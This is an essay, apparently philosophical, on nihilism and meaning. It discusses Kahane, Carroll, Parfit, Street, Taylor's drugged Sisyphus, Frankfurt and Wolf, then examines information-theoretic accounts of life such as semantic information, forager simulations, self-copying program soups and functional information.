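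This prediction is more plausible for bird-watching than for love. Parents' love for their baby does not usually depend on first judging it to be valuable, and they would probably still run after the baby if a philosopher convinced them that nothing has value. Kahane allows that our animal drives would survive, so he needs a reason to think that such attachments are not among them. Error theorists also seem to live much as other people do. Kahane answers that most of them have doubts only about morality, and that those who go further may not really believe what they assert. That may be true, but it makes his prediction very hard to test.

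If Kahane is even partly right, anyone who answers nihilism by saying that things matter because we care about them has a problem. Some people care about justice because they think it would matter even if they didn't care. If they became convinced that it matters only because they care, they might well care less.

### Carroll on caring about the universe

The physicist Sean Carroll answers nihilism this way in *The Big Picture* (2016). In a passage quoted on the blog *Reading The Big Picture*, he writes that the universe does not care about us but we care about it, and that this caring is "the only source of 'mattering' in any cosmic sense". To find out whether something matters, we have to ask whether it matters to someone.

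Carroll also traces caring to the needs of living things, which have to eat, drink and metabolise to stay alive. In humans this restlessness takes the form of constant desire. Evolution supplied our first desires, and consciousness lets us change them by learning, talking to other people and thinking about ourselves. In his post *Big Picture Part Six*, Carroll accepts that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". He says that we construct our ethical principles from our desires and cares, an approach he borrows from the philosopher Sharon Street, and that these principles are no less valuable for being subjective.

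Brian Keating (2016), reviewing *The Big Picture* in Physics Today, liked most of the book but found the claim that human values can emerge from "patterns" to be "unconvincing". He pointed out that humanity's record is very mixed and wondered what initial conditions could have started a trend towards goodness and caring.

Whether this complaint succeeds depends on what "values" means. If it means the things people value, their emergence from physical patterns is not especially mysterious, since people emerged from those patterns too. If it means standards that people ought to live up to, no description of patterns will produce them, but Carroll agrees with that. He needs the same premise Hare did, that to matter is to matter to somebody, and physics cannot establish it.

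Carroll's mention of "persons" is also a problem. He writes that our emergence brought meaning and mattering into the world. Kahane considers a prehistoric mammal dying in agony. If all value comes from human attitudes, its agony was bad because of attitudes that would not exist for millions of years, which is hard to believe. Carroll could avoid this by counting the animal's own desperate wish for the pain to stop, or whatever it had in place of a wish, but then he would have to accept that things mattered long before humans existed.

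Kahane distinguishes the source of value from cosmic importance, which is how important something is when we consider the whole universe. Even if human concern is the source of all value, we can still ask how cosmically important we are. The answer depends on what else of value exists, as in his explanation of why the night sky makes us feel small. Millions of other civilisations would make us a much smaller part of what matters. A perfect God would overshadow us even more, so Kahane thinks that God's existence would make us less cosmically important, the opposite of what some believers expect.

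One might object that the universe is full of valuable things that are not alive. If the Grand Canyon has value even with nobody to look at it, then so do the trillions of canyons that probably exist on other planets, and their combined value might outweigh ours. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because of all the canyons. He concludes that canyons either have value only as things to contemplate, or have a kind of value that could never outweigh that of sentient beings.

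This is little comfort to an individual, because even if humanity is the most important thing in the universe, each of us shares the Earth with billions of other people. Carroll is right that we could be special in an indifferent universe, but that requires both that we care about things and that hardly anyone else is out there.

### Parfit and Street on "really" mattering

Derek Parfit thought Hare had given the student the wrong help. Kahane quotes him as saying that Hare, because of his theory of what moral language does, did not try to remind the student that some things, such as suffering, do matter. For Parfit, the fact that an act would put someone in agony counts against it, whatever anybody wants. In *On What Matters* (2011), he writes that normativity "is either an illusion, or involves irreducibly normative facts", meaning facts about reasons that we cannot restate as facts about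 psychology or anything else in nature. According to The New York Review of Books, he held that without objective reasons or values nothing could truly matter, however much we cared about it. Mark Schroeder, in *What matters about metaethics?*, quotes Parfit as saying that without such irreducible truths, he and the moral philosophers Sidgwick and Ross "would have wasted much of our lives".

Street replied to Parfit in "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters" (2017), which appeared in the collection *Does Anything Really Matter?* According to Fritz McDonald's 2018 review of the collection, she accuses Parfit of conflating the question of whether we have reasons to do things with the question of whether we have reasons that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. She answers yes to the first and no to the second. In her view, a person's reasons depend on that person's own evaluative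 attitudes and the ordinary facts.

Street's theory is better than the one Hare offered the student because, as Andrew Sepielli observes in another review of the collection, it can easily allow that people are wrong about what they ought to do. If the student cares about his health but does not know that cigarettes damage the lungs, he has a reason to stop smoking that he is not aware of.

We can locate the disagreement by putting the nihilist's argument like this:

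1. Nothing matters independently of everyone's attitudes.
2. If nothing matters independently of everyone's attitudes, then nothing matters.
3. So nothing matters.

Parfit and Street both reject the conclusion. Parfit accepts step 2, so he has to deny step 1. Street has to deny step 2 instead, since she accepts step 1, partly because of an argument from evolution. Their dispute over whether things need to "really" matter is therefore about step 2, the conceptual premise in Kahane's version of the argument.

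A man might not care at all about some agony he will suffer next year, even if he knew all the facts and thought clearly about everything else he values. Parfit would say that he has a strong reason to avoid the agony and is making a mistake. Street has to say that he has no such reason, although other people may have reasons to help him. Many people will find Parfit's verdict more believable. The case bears on step 1 because it suggests that some reasons do not depend on attitudes, but it does not show that *all* reasons would disappear if those ones did. In Street's view, a mother who loves her child would still have a reason to feed the child.

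Parfit would answer that what remains is only a fact about what moves the mother. It explains why she feeds the child but does not count in favour of her doing so. This is their central disagreement, and neither side can settle it by pointing out that she cares, because both agree that she does.

Other contributors to the collection think that Parfit left out some options. Sepielli reports Larry Temkin's suggestion that there are many kinds of value between the robust ones Parfit wanted and the weaker ones he thought were hardly better than nihilism. Values might depend on minds, or differ between groups, and still be worth taking seriously. Peter Railton argues that facts about reasons could be natural facts under another description. Our concept of heat picks out whatever melts solids and produces certain sensations, and physicists discovered what that is. In the same way, our concept of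 what we have most reason to do might pick out some natural property, such as maximising happiness, that fills the right role in our decisions. Parfit insisted that a claim about such a property would not be normative.

Street could have told Hare's student that his concern for his friends already gave him reasons to get up in the morning. If he had then asked whether his friends were worth caring about regardless of how anyone felt, she would have had to say that they were not, and that he did not need them to be.

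## Sisyphus made to love his stone

If our reasons depend on what we care about, as Street thinks, it shouldn't matter how pointless the object of our care is or how we came to care about it. Richard Taylor defended a similar view in "The Meaning of Life", a chapter of his book *Good and Evil* (1970). Moncavo (2020) reports that Metz thinks the chapter is probably the most widely read discussion of life's meaning among contemporary philosophers.

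Taylor starts from the Greek myth in which the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, starting again each time it rolls back down. Taylor argues that this is meaningless because nothing ever comes of it, not because it is painful or hard. It would be just as meaningless, he says, if the stone were a pebble. He then changes the story in two ways.

In one version, Sisyphus's stones stay at the top and become part of a beautiful and lasting temple. In the other, they still roll back, but the gods put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll stones. Whenever he gets one to the top, he is restless to start again, and the gods have promised that he always can.

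At first Taylor favours the temple. He says an activity has meaning if it leads to some significant and more or less lasting end, and the drug provides no such end. Later in the chapter he changes his mind. If Sisyphus finished the temple, he would have nothing to do but look at it for eternity and would be infinitely bored. The drugged Sisyphus always has something to do that he wants to do, and Taylor concludes that this is the only kind of meaning worth having.

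The argument from boredom is weak. Sisyphus would be bored because he had run out of things to do, and the gods could fix that by asking for a second temple. Taylor also varies both the worker's attitude and what the work produces, since his temple-builder hates the work and his stone-roller loves it. A fairer test would give both men the drug, so that each loves his work, and would give both endless work to do. One would leave behind temples that people enjoy, and be pleased that they do, while the other would leave nothing. Most of us would rather be the builder. If that preference is sound, wanting to do the work is not the only thing that counts, though the temples might count only because other people care about them.

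Albert Camus also thought that Sisyphus could be happy, but for nearly the opposite reason. In Camus (1942), *Myth of Sisyphus*, Sisyphus is allowed to leave the underworld, enjoys the sun and the sea so much that he refuses to go back, and is given the stone as punishment. He knows that the work is futile and scorns the gods who imposed it, whereas Taylor's drug would leave him no reason to scorn them.

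### Glow-worms and a ruined farm

Taylor thinks that all living things resemble Sisyphus. In certain caves in New Zealand, glow-worm larvae let down sticky threads to catch the insects that come to their light. The larvae eventually turn into winged adults without mouthparts, which live for a day or two, mate and lay eggs, and often end up in the threads of other larvae. The only result is more glow-worms. Some cicadas spend seventeen years underground for a brief flight, and some birds cross the globe every year so that their young can do the same. Humans are more complicated, but we mostly work to raise children who will work to raise their own. Taylor says the difference is that Sisyphus goes back for the stone himself, while we leave that to the next generation.

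Taylor asks us to picture a ruined farmhouse, with a broken crib and a piece of a sled among the weeds. If the people who built it came back, they would be very sad, and might ask what it had all been worth. They did not need to ask while they lived there, because they were absorbed in what they were doing. "The day was sufficient to itself," he writes. He says much the same of the glow-worm, whose life looks pointless to us but would look different from within.

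The farm is a poor parallel to the stone, because the family wanted to keep their children warm and fed, and they succeeded. The house fell down decades later, but that doesn't undo their success, just as the return of a headache next year doesn't undo the good of Nagel's aspirin. The glow-worm raises a different problem, because it may have no point of view from which anything looks worthwhile. It is certainly disposed to catch insects, but when Taylor speaks of its "will", he assumes that it is also affected by how the hunt goes, as the farmers were by a bad harvest.

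### Would the drugged Sisyphus really care?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and caring about it. In *The importance of what we care about* (1982), he argues that someone who cares about a thing identifies with it, in the sense that he stands to lose when it is damaged and to gain when it does well. He keeps paying attention to it and directs his behaviour accordingly. A want can be much slighter. You might want an ice cream, find the shop shut and never think of it again, whereas a father who cares about his daughter's health keeps worrying after the doctor's surgery has closed.

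Frankfurt also thinks that we seldom choose what to care about. A man can decide that his career will matter more to him than his children, and then find, when the school telephones, that it does not. He intended to change his will but failed. He cannot bring himself to ignore the call, a constraint that Frankfurt calls "volitional necessity". Yet he does not feel overpowered by an outside force, because the concern that moves him is his own.

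In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt explains what makes a desire a person's own. We can step back from our desires and either accept or disown them. He imagines being suddenly struck by a desire to kill the son he loves. Some philosophers would say that this desire gives him a reason to do so, though a very weak one that his other reasons easily outweigh. Frankfurt says that it gives him no reason at all. A person who has a desire still has to settle whether to identify with it, and he has a reason to satisfy it only if he does.

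Whether Sisyphus cares about rolling stones depends on how he regards his desire to do it. Taylor calls the desire a compulsive impulse and an obsession, which suggests a man who can't help rolling the stone and wishes he could stop. That man does not care about rolling stones, and on Frankfurt's view he has no more reason to do it than someone with an obsessive thought has to believe it. But Taylor also says that Sisyphus embraces his fate. If he is glad to have the desire, clears grit from the path, frets about a crack in the stone and would refuse an antidote to the desire, he seems to meet Frankfurt's standard for caring. He is even vulnerable to loss, because he would be wretched if the gods broke their promise that he will never be without his stone.

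The same standard excludes many creatures that seem to care. Frankfurt holds that small children and nonhuman animals follow their strongest impulse because they cannot step back from it. This would mean a toddler screaming for her mother wants her mother without caring about her. It seems better to say that the toddler cares, and that Frankfurt has described a more reflective kind of caring that adults are capable of.

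One might still object that the concern is not really Sisyphus's, because the gods put it there. Frankfurt thinks the concern's history is irrelevant, because we take responsibility for our attitudes by identifying with them now, whether or not we brought them about. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues instead that our cares are autonomous only if they have the right kind of source, which includes some freedom to have formed different ones. Frankfurt worries about such freedom because someone who could come to care about anything at all would have no basis for choosing, so the choice would be arbitrary.

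The drug makes the objection look stronger than it is. It may have given Sisyphus both the desire and his approval of the desire, so his approval is not an independent check. But our own approval is not fully independent either, since natural selection and our upbringing helped produce both our love for our children and our belief that loving them is good. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a concern, hardly any of our concerns would count. Hormones can help a mother bond with her baby, for example, and learning this gives her no reason to conclude that she never cared.

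The drug is disturbing because the gods chose the desire to fit the punishment, and because it drove out every other interest Sisyphus had. Jailers who drugged a prisoner into loving his cell would wrong him in the same way, by taking away his wish to leave and his desire for anything outside. That would be a serious wrong, but it does not show that his enjoyment of the cell is fake.

### Wolf's goldfish

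Even if Sisyphus truly cares, we might think his life is missing something. Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that it is missing meaning, which "arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on it. You have to love something worthy of love and engage with it actively, for example by making it, protecting it or helping it to flourish. Wolf distinguishes meaning from both happiness and morality. When she stays up all night sewing the wings on her daughter's butterfly costume, she does it out of love, though she would be happier asleep and has no duty to do it.

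Wolf's counterexamples are people who love something unworthy. One smokes cannabis all day, and another does endless Sudoku. A man lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand, and a woman devotes her life to her goldfish. All of them feel fulfilled. If we still think their lives lack something, it cannot be a good feeling, since they already have that. Wolf infers that the missing element must be a connection to something whose value does not come from their own interest in it. She allows that a goldfish's comfort may be worth something, but says it does not merit a life's devotion when so much else is available.

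As Wolf acknowledges, Frankfurt does not accept that our loves must be worthy to give our lives meaning. But he does not think all objects of concern are equally good. In the 1982 essay he considers someone who cares about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. By caring, this person makes avoiding the cracks important to himself, and his mistake is to have given that importance to something that was not worth it. So for Frankfurt, the drugged Sisyphus could be right that the stone is important to him, and the stone could still be a poor thing to care about.

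Wolf suspects that the drug may even leave Sisyphus worse off. She can think of only two ways anyone could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug deludes him into seeing something in it that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so that he no longer notices how boring it is. But there seems to be a third way, which is to like the activity without being deluded or dulled. Hillwalkers climb to a summit and come back down to the same car park, and many do it again the next weekend, knowing that nothing comes of it.

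Wolf could answer that in that case Sisyphus enjoys his work without finding it fulfilling. In her view, finding something fulfilling partly means seeing it as independently good, which is why nobody calls eating a ripe peach fulfilling. This is a fair point about the word, but it weakens the charge that Sisyphus is deluded. If he makes no claims about the value of stone-rolling, he is not mistaken about anything, and he may forever enjoy something as good as eating peaches.

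She has a better argument for why we want more than this. People want their lives to be valuable from some point of view besides their own, and they want not to be alone in what they value. An artist whom everyone scorns may keep going because she thinks the work is good and that others will one day see it. The artist wants the work to be good, and merely feeling that it is would not satisfy her, just as feeling that you have friends does not satisfy the wish to have some. This explains why most of us would be dismayed to find we had spent our lives rolling a stone, but not why Sisyphus should be, since the drug has left him with only one desire.

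### Worth caring about, according to whom?

The obvious reply to Wolf is a dilemma. Either "worthy of love" refers to a standard independent of what anyone cares about, in which case she has brought back the objective values that Mackie denied, or it means that other people care about the thing too. The second option looks too easy to satisfy, because thousands of people can be wrong about what has value just as one person can. Wolf herself asks whether it would help if a spectator enjoyed watching Sisyphus, or if all the neighbours were deeply concerned about the goldfish, and finds it puzzling that this should make such a difference.

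Wolf also considers the idea that a thing is valuable if a sufficiently informed and sensitive judge would value it. This faces a version of the *Euthyphro* problem. If the judge's approval makes the thing valuable, we need to know why an imaginary person's approval can do this when a real person's cannot. If the judge only detects value, we still don't know what value is. Wolf concludes that the objectivity of value is "an unsolved problem in philosophy". She insists only that people can be mistaken about what is worthwhile. For example, a young lawyer might think that he is serving justice by defending an unscrupulous corporation. Conversely, Tolstoy went through a period when he could see no value in his own novels.

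Street can accept that someone like the lawyer is mistaken, since he is wrong by his own standards. Sisyphus is a harder case for her. If he cares only about rolling stones, he has no other standard to violate, so Street has to say that he makes no mistake in rolling them. Wolf can say that he is wasting his devotion, but she admits she has no satisfactory account of the value that would make this true.

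Two commentators in Wolf's book think she does not need one. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly says that the woman fulfilled entirely by her goldfish does not exist. Anyone who claimed to be that woman would probably be wrong about ordinary facts, such as whether the fish understands her, or lack things people need, such as friendship and the chance to get better at something. But if a child with a severe intellectual disability learns with great effort to look after a goldfish, he may gain pride, skill and company from it, and Arpaly accepts that it gives his life meaning. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes a quiet student who loved horses. She started with riding lessons, went on to study the history of horses, made most of her close friends through riding and chose her university for its riding team. Haidt thinks the only difference between riding horses and racing lawnmowers is that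 few people could build that sort of life around lawnmowers.

These are good explanations of why we would not want to be the goldfish woman. They also explain why we would refuse to trade our present lives for life on the gods' drug, since we have needs that stone-rolling would not meet. But they do not explain what is wrong with Sisyphus's life once he has taken the drug, because the gods have changed his needs. Wolf makes a related objection, asking what is so good about doing whatever is in one's nature. Taylor's answer was that there is nothing else to do. His migrating birds would be miserable in a comfortable cage because flying is "in their veins", as stone-rolling is in Sisyphus's.

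Wolf's most helpful answer is about basketball. There is presumably nothing valuable about throwing a ball through a hoop while others try to stop you. But once people took an interest in it, they developed skills, formed teams and friendships, and began to coach it and write about it, and it is now worth giving a good part of one's life to. She thinks the sonnet probably began in the same way. A shared interest can start something valuable, but it does not make its object valuable merely by existing, and people can be wrong about whether something valuable has come of it.

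This partly escapes the dilemma, because it makes value depend on what people care about without letting any individual or group simply decree it. If Sisyphus had rivals, a disputed best time and apprentices to teach, Wolf would have to take seriously the possibility that stone-rolling had become worthwhile, even though every stone still rolled back. The trouble with Sisyphus in the myth would then be that he is alone and has nothing to learn, which is close to what Arpaly and Haidt said. But a sceptic can still ask why skill and friendship are worth having, and to answer, Wolf again needs an account of value, which she does not have.

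Taylor himself later came to think that a meaningful life requires more than desire. In *The Meaning of Life (III)*, he argues that only creative lives are meaningful. That would exclude the drugged Sisyphus and perhaps include the builder of temples, but it would also exclude many devoted nurses.

### Vultures and a failed plot

Wolf thinks that doing something worthwhile without caring about it is no better than caring about something worthless. She imagines that the noise of Sisyphus's stone scares off vultures that would otherwise spread disease in a nearby village. She doubts that this makes his life any more meaningful if he neither knows nor cares about it. That seems right about his life, but the villagers' health still matters, at least to them, so an activity can matter a great deal without mattering to the person who does it.

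Robert Adams, another commentator, questioned whether a meaningful life has to feel fulfilling, citing Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. It would be odd to say that Stauffenberg found the plot fulfilling or that it made him feel good, yet few lives have a better claim to meaning. Wolf agrees, and gives up the idea that one particular feeling is essential. She still thinks that some positive attachment is necessary and that love alone may not supply it, since a woman can love her husband and children but feel trapped and empty as a housewife. Stauffenberg's case also counts against Taylor's first definition of meaning, which required a significant and lasting result, because the plot did not achieve its main aim.

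So a person probably has to care about an activity for it to give their life meaning, at least in Wolf's sense of "meaning". Sisyphus's caring is enough to make the stone matter to him, even if the gods made him care by putting something in his veins. It also gives a passer-by a reason not to block his path, if the misery this would cause him is bad, as most of us believe. But it doesn't give the passer-by a reason to take up stone-rolling, or to think that Sisyphus has found something worth an eternity of effort.

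## Rocks, hurricanes, self-copying programs and food-storing birds

Sisyphus could already care about things before the gods drugged him. The complexity claim also covers systems that may not be able to care. To test it, we need to look at how organised information lasts in nature.

A pattern can last in at least four ways. A rock keeps the print of a fossil shell because stone changes very slowly. A hurricane keeps its spiral shape for days, even as new air passes through it, because the warm sea keeps supplying it with energy. A computer program can outlast any particular disk if something keeps copying it. A bird that hides seeds in autumn survives the winter partly because it remembers where they are, and everything stored in its genes and brain survives with it. Unlike the rock and the hurricane, the bird needs information about its surroundings.

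### Which information does a bird need?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a way to measure this difference. They divide the world into a system, such as a bird, and its environment, such as the forest it lives in, and choose a timescale τ, such as a year. Because the theory deals in probabilities, it applies to a whole population of birds in their forests. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a bird starts in state x while its forest is in state y. The syntactic information between the two is their mutual information,

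I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The mutual information between a bird and its forest is zero if you can learn nothing about the forest from the bird's state. It is high for a bird that has hidden seeds, because the bird remembers where they are.

Next they need a viability function, a number for the degree to which the system still exists at time τ. They use the negative of the Shannon entropy of the system's state at that time:

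V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A bird's molecules can be arranged in far more ways when it is dead than when it is alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that there are about 2 to the power of 46 million ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium for every way that makes a living one. So if a population has high entropy, meaning that it is spread over a great many states, most of its members cannot be alive.

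Now suppose we give every bird the memory of a bird from some other forest. The memories are still normal and so are the forests, but they no longer match. Mathematically, we replace p(x, y) with p(x)p(y), which makes the mutual information zero. We then let a year pass with and without this scrambling, and compare:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this difference the value of information. From it we can tell that some of the birds' information affects their survival, but not which part. To find out, they consider partial scramblings, which make some states of the environment indistinguishable to the system and leave the rest alone. They pick the scrambling that preserves the least mutual information among those that leave viability unchanged, and call the amount it preserves the semantic information.

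Their worked example has five places in a row, with food in one of them and an agent in the middle. The agent starts with exact information about where the food is, which comes to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It moves towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one place of it. If the food is in any of the three central places, the agent can eat immediately, so it doesn't need to tell those places apart. It only needs to distinguish the left end, the right end and the three central places as a group, which have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Shannon's formula gives about 1.37 bits for that, so the agent could lose the other 0.95 bits and live just as long.

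The number of bits a system acquires is a poor guide to how useful they are. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules of energy in one of two places, and a system with time to visit only one of them. The system needs one bit to know where to go, and thermodynamics requires it to use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to acquire that bit at room temperature. Without it, the system would miss the hamburger half the time and lose 500,000 joules on average. Acquiring a thousand more bits about the wallpaper would require at least a thousand times as much energy and wouldn't help the system find the hamburger.

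Information can also be harmful. In another version of the five-place model, the agent moves away from the food it has located. Its information then has negative value, because the agent would do better if its memory were scrambled. The information still counts as semantic because it affects whether the agent survives.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the theory to a rock, a hurricane and a bird. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year. If we move a hurricane to another patch of warm Caribbean sea with cool air above it, it will be in much the same condition an hour later. The hurricane needs warm water but not information about where to find it, because it does nothing to look for it. If we move birds to unfamiliar forests after they have hidden their food, many will starve. So the value of information is high for the bird and very low for the rock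 and the hurricane.

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, treat the use of semantic information as one of the most distinctive features of living things. They suggest that hurricanes may sustain themselves without it.

But the result for hurricanes depends on where we move them. Because of the Earth's rotation, northern hurricanes spin anticlockwise and southern ones clockwise. If we shuffled hurricanes between the hemispheres, about half would be spinning the wrong way for their new location, and many of those would presumably weaken within days. The direction of spin would then carry up to one bit of semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on the starting distribution, the timescale and the boundary between system and environment. They suggest that scientists could choose these objectively by finding whichever choice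 makes the measures largest. That method might assign hurricanes the one bit, but nobody would conclude from this that a hurricane cares which hemisphere it is in.

Hurricanes are also a problem for the complexity claim. They are complicated by most standards, yet they do nothing to protect information.

### How much a forager can do without

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated animal looking for food. The forager moves across a flat square at constant speed, burning fuel as it goes, and dies when the fuel runs out. Food keeps appearing in random places and decaying. The forager can detect food up to four units away and picks up any within one unit. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and keeps going in that direction until it eats something. The viability function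 is the forager's expected lifetime.

The researchers scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. At noise level η, which runs from 0 to 1, the direction the forager turns is off by a random angle of up to 180η degrees either way. Each detection gives it log₂(1/η) bits of information. The researchers simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

At a noise level of 0.05, the error is at most 9 degrees, and each detection gives log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. At a noise level of 0.25, the error can reach 45 degrees, and each detection gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A forager heading for food at the very edge of its sensor's range will pass close enough to pick it up if its aim is off by less than about 14.5 degrees. It therefore never misses at the lower noise level, but at the higher one it misses about two times in three and carries on in the wrong direction until it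 happens to run into something else.

The threshold comes from the same geometry. If r is the distance at which the forager can pick up food and R is the range of its sensor, then

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

With r = 1 and R = 4, the threshold noise level is about 0.08, or 3.6 bits per detection. Below it, extra noise shortens the forager's life only slightly, by making its routes to the food crooked. Above it, life expectancy falls steeply. The threshold does not depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, and it was the same for foragers that search by wandering at random.

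A perfect sensor would supply infinitely many bits, because it would specify the direction exactly. Yet a forager with a perfect sensor would live only slightly longer than one that gets 3.6 bits. This makes it hard to derive a drive to preserve information from a drive to survive. A system that did everything it could to survive would have no use for most of the information available to it, and if storing information took energy, it would do better to discard most of it.

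In some environments a forager needs no information at all. Sowinski and colleagues calculate the expected lifetime of a forager whose sensor gives it no information about direction:

V(0) = (s₀/μ) / (1 − v/v*)

Here s₀/μ is how long the forager's starting fuel would last without food, v is its speed, and v* is the speed at which it would find enough food by chance to replace the fuel it burns. In the main simulation v was 40% of v*, so a forager without directional information lived about 1.7 times as long as its starting fuel would have lasted. As v approaches v*, that forager's expected lifetime grows without limit. So whether a system has semantic information depends on its circumstances as well as its nature. A well-fed cat does not need to know where the mice are, but it may still want very much to catch one.

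### Programs that copy themselves

The forager's designers gave it a sensor and a way to use it. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) looked for self-copying programs that nobody had designed. They filled a computer's memory with a "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. The programming language had only ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible byte values did nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and cut it in half again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners while running. The researchers set no target, and the computer never scored programs or removed the bad ones.

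In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutations. When they stopped the runs after 128 epochs, it happened in only 3 of 1,000. They concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, and less because of lucky starting programs or mutations. One self-copier was a loop that copied itself into its partner a byte at a time. The copy came out backwards but still worked because the program was a palindrome.

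Such a program preserves its own information by overwriting that of other programs. An exact description of the random soup would take about 67 million bits. If identical copies of one program filled the soup, 512 bits and an instruction to repeat them would be enough. The researchers also gave each of the eight million bytes in one soup a unique label and followed the labels as programs copied the bytes. About three million labels survived without a takeover, but after one, copies of a few labels dominated the soup.

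In July 2026 some of the same researchers published a reanalysis, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the original study could recognise self-copiers only once the copiers had taken over. They built a detector that tests a single program by running it with random partners for five generations and checking whether at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably reappear. They then compared the soup with a much simpler process, in which a computer generates random programs and tests each one.

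| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, with instructions half the time | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

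Completely random sampling was about six times slower than the soup at finding self-copiers, but a little tuning made it much faster. The tuning does use some knowledge of the language. For example, the byte 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. Even so, Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way of finding self-copiers. It does let them spread, since programs that never meet cannot overwrite each other. When the researchers blocked interactions that built up long chains of copied fragments, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

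This weakens the suggestion that the soup was gradually building towards self-copying. A short program that copies itself can arise by chance and then multiply without having a goal.

Not every sufficiently complex system produces self-copiers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language that has only one instruction but can express any computation. The shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes long in a variant. No self-copier arose spontaneously in either soup, even after billions of executions.

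In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules, that can carry out any computation. They proved that no pattern in it can copy itself, apart from trivial cases. Its computing units halt whenever they meet each other or each other's tracks, so they can never pass on the information that copying would require. This makes it hard to see why complexity should guarantee that a system comes to care about anything, since even the ability to carry out any computation does not guarantee self-copying.

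### A law of increasing functional information?

Perhaps the complexity claim needs a broader principle of nature behind it. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, proposed a law that might seem to provide one. It concerns functional information, an idea the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. If F is the fraction of a system's possible arrangements that perform some function at least as well as a given one, then its functional information is

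I = −log₂ F

For example, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strands of RNA ten units long. If 1,024 of them bind a certain molecule at least as well as a given strand does, F is 1/1,024 and that strand has 10 bits of functional information. A strand that binds it better than all the others has 20 bits. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), Szostak measured functional information in the laboratory as he repeatedly selected the RNA strands that bound best and mutated them, and it rose towards the theoretical maximum.

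The proposed law is that functional information increases whenever a system takes on many different arrangements and something selects among them for a function. Wong and colleagues intend it to cover stars and minerals as well as living things. In their terms, minerals show "static persistence" because they are stable, while stars, hurricanes and organisms show "dynamic persistence" because processes keep them going. They add a third kind of selection, which favours systems that can keep inventing new functions. One of their examples is the growing variety of minerals, from about 20 kinds that condensed from the gas around ageing stars to more than 5,900 now known on Earth. Robert Hazen and Michael Wong, two of the proposal's main authors, have extended the argument in a book, *Time's Second Arrow*, according to Carnegie Science.

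Critics doubt that anyone could test the law. The astrobiologist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that she could not see what an experiment would look for or how anyone would control it. Hazen concedes that we cannot calculate functional information for most physical objects, even a single cell, because we would have to know how well every possible arrangement works. He compares this to the asteroid belt, which we can steer spacecraft through without calculating its exact motions. But we can check an approximate orbit by observing the asteroid, and nobody knows how to check an estimate of a cell's functional information. The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman, however, says the proposal has made these questions legitimate.

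Biologists have other complaints. Lynch (2025), in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, accuses physicists, chemists and geologists of announcing new principles of evolution, apparently without knowing the theory biologists already have. Another critic, Root-Bernstein, argued that complexity evolves like any other trait and that the proposal did not account for how common simple organisms are.

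*Reply to Root-Bernstein* (Wong, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) makes the law much less useful to a defender of the complexity claim. Wong and colleagues accept that most of the universe may be in a low-complexity state and that the complexity of atoms and minerals may level off. They deny that information pushes evolution towards a goal, and compare it to mass, a quantity we can measure and use to describe how nature behaves. They add that they never claimed that functional information has objective moral value. So even if the law is true, it describes how selection affects systems without implying anything about what they want.

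The formula also doesn't specify which function to consider. Wong and colleagues note that an enzyme may have a lot of functional information for one reaction and almost none for most others. A rock's score will depend on whether we are interested in its hardness or its usefulness as a doorstop. Once we have chosen a function, the number of arrangements that perform it is an objective matter. We could choose persistence, as Wong and colleagues often do. The danger is that the law then comes close to the claim that the things we find around us are the ones that are good at lasting.

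### What the viability function assumes

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory involves a similar choice. They say the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist", meaning that it comes from outside the system. They defend this choice by arguing that we can define viability for any physical system, and that a system nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else. Sowinski and colleagues nevertheless describe viability as defined from within, and Bartlett and colleagues call it an emergent property of how a system and its environment behave. Kolchinsky is an author of all three papers.

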